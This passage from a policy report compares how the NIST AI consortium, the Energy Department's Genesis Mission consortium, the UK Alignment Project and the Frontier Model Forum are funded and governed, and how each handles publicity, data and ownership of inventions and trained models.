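The amendment restricts what members can say in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives the one approved statement, which describes the consortium's purpose and adds that NIST does not endorse any commercial products or evaluate them under the consortium. Members can repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send the text of an op-ed or similar article to NIST for its press office to review and clear.

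NIST has a good reason for part of this rule, because a company could otherwise imply in an advertisement that the government had approved its model. But a ban on misleading claims of endorsement would have solved that problem. The broader rule also makes it hard for a union or a civil rights group to explain publicly what the consortium is doing, or why the group disagrees. NIST has published little about the work, so members were the most likely source of independent accounts of it.

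It is unclear whether the amendment changes the rules on inventions. NIST's public explanations cover the new name, the research scope, public statements and the people whom each member assigns to the work, but not intellectual property. The public-domain rule may therefore still apply, but a company thinking of joining should check the contract. It should also check the fee, because PolicyRisk describes membership as free, though its summary may reflect a notice that doesn't mention the $1,000.

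Organizations outside the United States can apply. Each member's contract must name everyone who takes part, even informally. This lets NIST know who has access, but a company can't bring in a specialist for even one afternoon without first amending the contract.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

Unlike the NIST consortium, which measures AI systems, the Energy Department's consortium uses AI to do science, including running experiments. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to connect the department's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI models, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

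The Department of Energy made its first agreements with individual organizations. In December 2025, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among them. A later department list of partners also includes companies that would use the tools, such as the lithium producer Albemarle and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials.

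In February 2026 the Department of Energy opened a broader consortium, which it chose TechWerx to administer. TechWerx, operated by the nonprofit research institute RTI International, is a "partnership intermediary", an outside organization that helps a federal agency find and work with partners. RTI International lists four working groups, on AI models, data, computing, and robotics and automation. The groups help members form teams, which then negotiate terms for particular projects. A company can therefore join without first agreeing on who would own future inventions.

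This is a cautious use of an outside operator compared with Natcast. TechWerx runs meetings and working groups, while the department and its 17 national laboratories keep the facilities and the research program, so the department could replace TechWerx without losing the laboratories.

### What the $800 million consists of

In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million through the consortium. *The Genesis Mission*, by the consultancy Everglade, reports 40 contributing organizations, which would make the average commitment about $20 million. It adds that members get access to shared computing, data and facilities.

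Most of the $800 million is probably not cash. *Genesis Mission*, a presentation about the program (Myshatyn, 2026), describes what members "intend to contribute" as computing power, AI tokens, technical expertise or in-kind support. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AI companies charge by the token, so contributing tokens means giving free use of a model. None of these four contributions can cover wages, such as a laboratory technician's. The announcement doesn't seem to have come with a separate figure for cash.

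In-kind contributions are still useful. A scientist who needs a million dollars' worth of computing is as well off with the computing as with the money. But the reported value depends on how the donor prices the contribution. Suppose a developer pledges tokens that have a list price of $20 million and cost it $8 million to supply, and the laboratories would have bought only $5 million worth. All three figures are defensible values for the gift. The headline total probably uses something closer to the list price.

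The tokens also tie researchers to the donor's models, as the credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab do. The risk of depending on one developer is smaller here because many competing developers are partners, so a laboratory that got poor results from one model could more easily try another.

### Terms for a funded Genesis project

Members don't receive federal money just for joining the consortium. The Energy Department funds projects through "other transactions", contracts that fall outside the usual rules for grants and purchases. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the approach is to "make a business deal that works for industry and government" (GovCIO Media, 2026).

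The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) gives applicants a set of documents. Under the main agreement, the department either pays for completed milestones or reimburses costs. Each agreement also includes one of two patent appendices and one of two data appendices, so there are eight possible combinations. The members of a project team also negotiate a project agreement among themselves.

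Under the milestone version, the department pays a company for each stage of work only after accepting it. The department has ten business days to respond and pays within 30 days of a proper request. Six months into the project, it decides whether to continue. Paying this way protects taxpayers if the company doesn't deliver, but the company must fund each stage in advance, which is harder for a start-up than for Microsoft. If the project requires cost sharing, the company can contribute cash or goods and services, normally from nonfederal sources.

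The rules for inventions, data and trained models are as follows:

| Output | Between the company and the government | Between the company and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | The standard Bayh-Dole patent clause or a simplified one | The project agreement |
| Data | "Open" or "proprietary" terms | The project agreement |
| Trained models | No separate appendix; the patent and data terms apply | The project agreement |

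Under the standard patent clause, the company keeps its inventions, subject to the government's usual Bayh-Dole rights. The company must disclose every invention before it receives a payment.

Trained models are the hardest output to allocate. Suppose a start-up uses a national laboratory's measurements to train a model that controls a fusion experiment. A patent might cover the control method, but the model itself is a very large set of numbers, which looks more like data than an invention. The laboratory may also feel that its measurements made the model valuable. The partners therefore need to decide in the project agreement who may keep the model, sell access to it, or train another model on its output. If they agree only to share "intellectual property", they could argue about this for years.

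The sample documents partly address trained models. A project agreement can include a data use agreement, an "AI Bridge" agreement for work with the department's laboratories, or both. The main agreement also requires the company to promise that, to the best of its knowledge after reasonable checks, its data and "AI artifacts" (presumably including trained models) infringe nobody else's rights. This promise could be uncomfortable for developers of large language models, because copyright owners have sued many such developers over training data.

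If the documents conflict, the main agreement comes first, and the data terms override the patent terms. A team that chose open data could therefore have to release material it had hoped to keep secret while applying for a patent. The department ordinarily publishes the projects' scientific reports online, but it withholds patentable material and protected data.

Foreign organizations can't receive this funding without a waiver, and the work must normally take place in the United States. The department also reviews teams for foreign influence. It can withhold or take back a payment, end the agreement, or demand that a person leave the project. The company can't appeal the review's decision. NIST can be more welcoming to foreign members because it asks them for help with measurement and doesn't give them money or a laboratory's unpublished data.

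The kit partly addresses the semiconductor industry's complaint that every federal consortium has its own rules. A company can read the main choices before it applies, and its lawyers can reuse what they learn on the next project. The partners will still have to negotiate how to divide the results among themselves, which is the part that matters most to them.

### The Alignment Project

The UK institute's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment, started in July 2025 with £15 million and later grew to £27 million. Its backers include the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft were among those that joined later. Part of Amazon's contribution is computing credits, so this total, too, combines money and services.

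Researchers propose their own projects and can ask for up to £1 million. The institute selects projects with help from outside experts. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects announced in February 2026, the average would be £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two.

A grantee's relationship with the fund is much simpler than a consortium member's relationship with its rivals. The grantee agrees with the institute on the work and the budget, and other grantees have no automatic claim on its results. British research grants usually leave inventions with the university or company that made them, and academics have their own reasons to publish. Grants work well for theory, which one team can do without anyone else's confidential information. They work less well for experiments that require access to the internal workings of a frontier model, because a grant doesn't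 oblige companies to provide that access, even if they support the fund.

OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in what alignment researchers find, since a serious flaw in current training methods would be expensive for both. Giving money through a government fund makes the grantees somewhat more independent of the companies. A researcher paid directly by OpenAI would have more reason to worry about publishing evidence of such a flaw. Grantees would lose some of this independence if the fund came to depend on the companies for most of its money.

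### The Frontier Model Forum

Some information is useful to competing developers but too sensitive for a group of 290. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum is a nonprofit funded by its members, and no government belongs to it. In 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

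Members gain from sharing warnings even though they compete. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's with small changes, so a warning from OpenAI could save Google from the same attack. A company that sends a warning reveals a fault in its own product, but it is more willing to do so when only five others will hear about it and each is likely to send back a warning one day.

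Leaving the government out makes the exchange easier in some ways. Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get the forum's records, and companies can share warnings without worrying that a regulator will use them against the sender. But the members don't learn what intelligence agencies know about attackers. The members are also still subject to antitrust law, so they can compare jailbreaks but would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to delay their next models.

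Outsiders see only what the forum chooses to publish, so they can't tell how often members send warnings or whether one of them reads the others' warnings without sending any. NIST's consortium has the same problem, although Congress can demand answers from NIST much more easily than from a private association.

### The four arrangements compared

| | NIST AI Consortium | Genesis Mission Consortium | Alignment Project | Frontier Model Forum |
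|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members, $1,000 a year plus work (2023 terms); NIST pays its staff | Members, largely in kind; the Energy Department funds selected projects | The British government, other public bodies, companies and philanthropies | Member companies |
| Who decides | NIST | The Energy Department; TechWerx administers | The UK institute, with outside experts | Member companies |
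| Who sees results | Members, then the public once NIST publishes | Project partners; the public sees reports without protected material | The grantee, then readers of what it publishes | Members; the public sees selected reports |
| Who owns outputs | Nobody, except for contractors' inventions (2023 terms) | Depends on the patent, data and project terms | Usually the grantee | Usually the company that produced them |

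A developer that discovered a new way to hijack AI agents could use the forum to warn its main competitors the same day, and the US center could test the attack under a separate agreement. The NIST consortium would be a better place to turn the discovery into a standard test, because any company could then use the test for free. If nobody knew how to prevent the attack, a university could ask the Alignment Project to fund a few years of research. Genesis would matter if a laboratory wanted to let an AI agent run its equipment, and its partners had to agree who would own the agent and who could see the data it had learned from.
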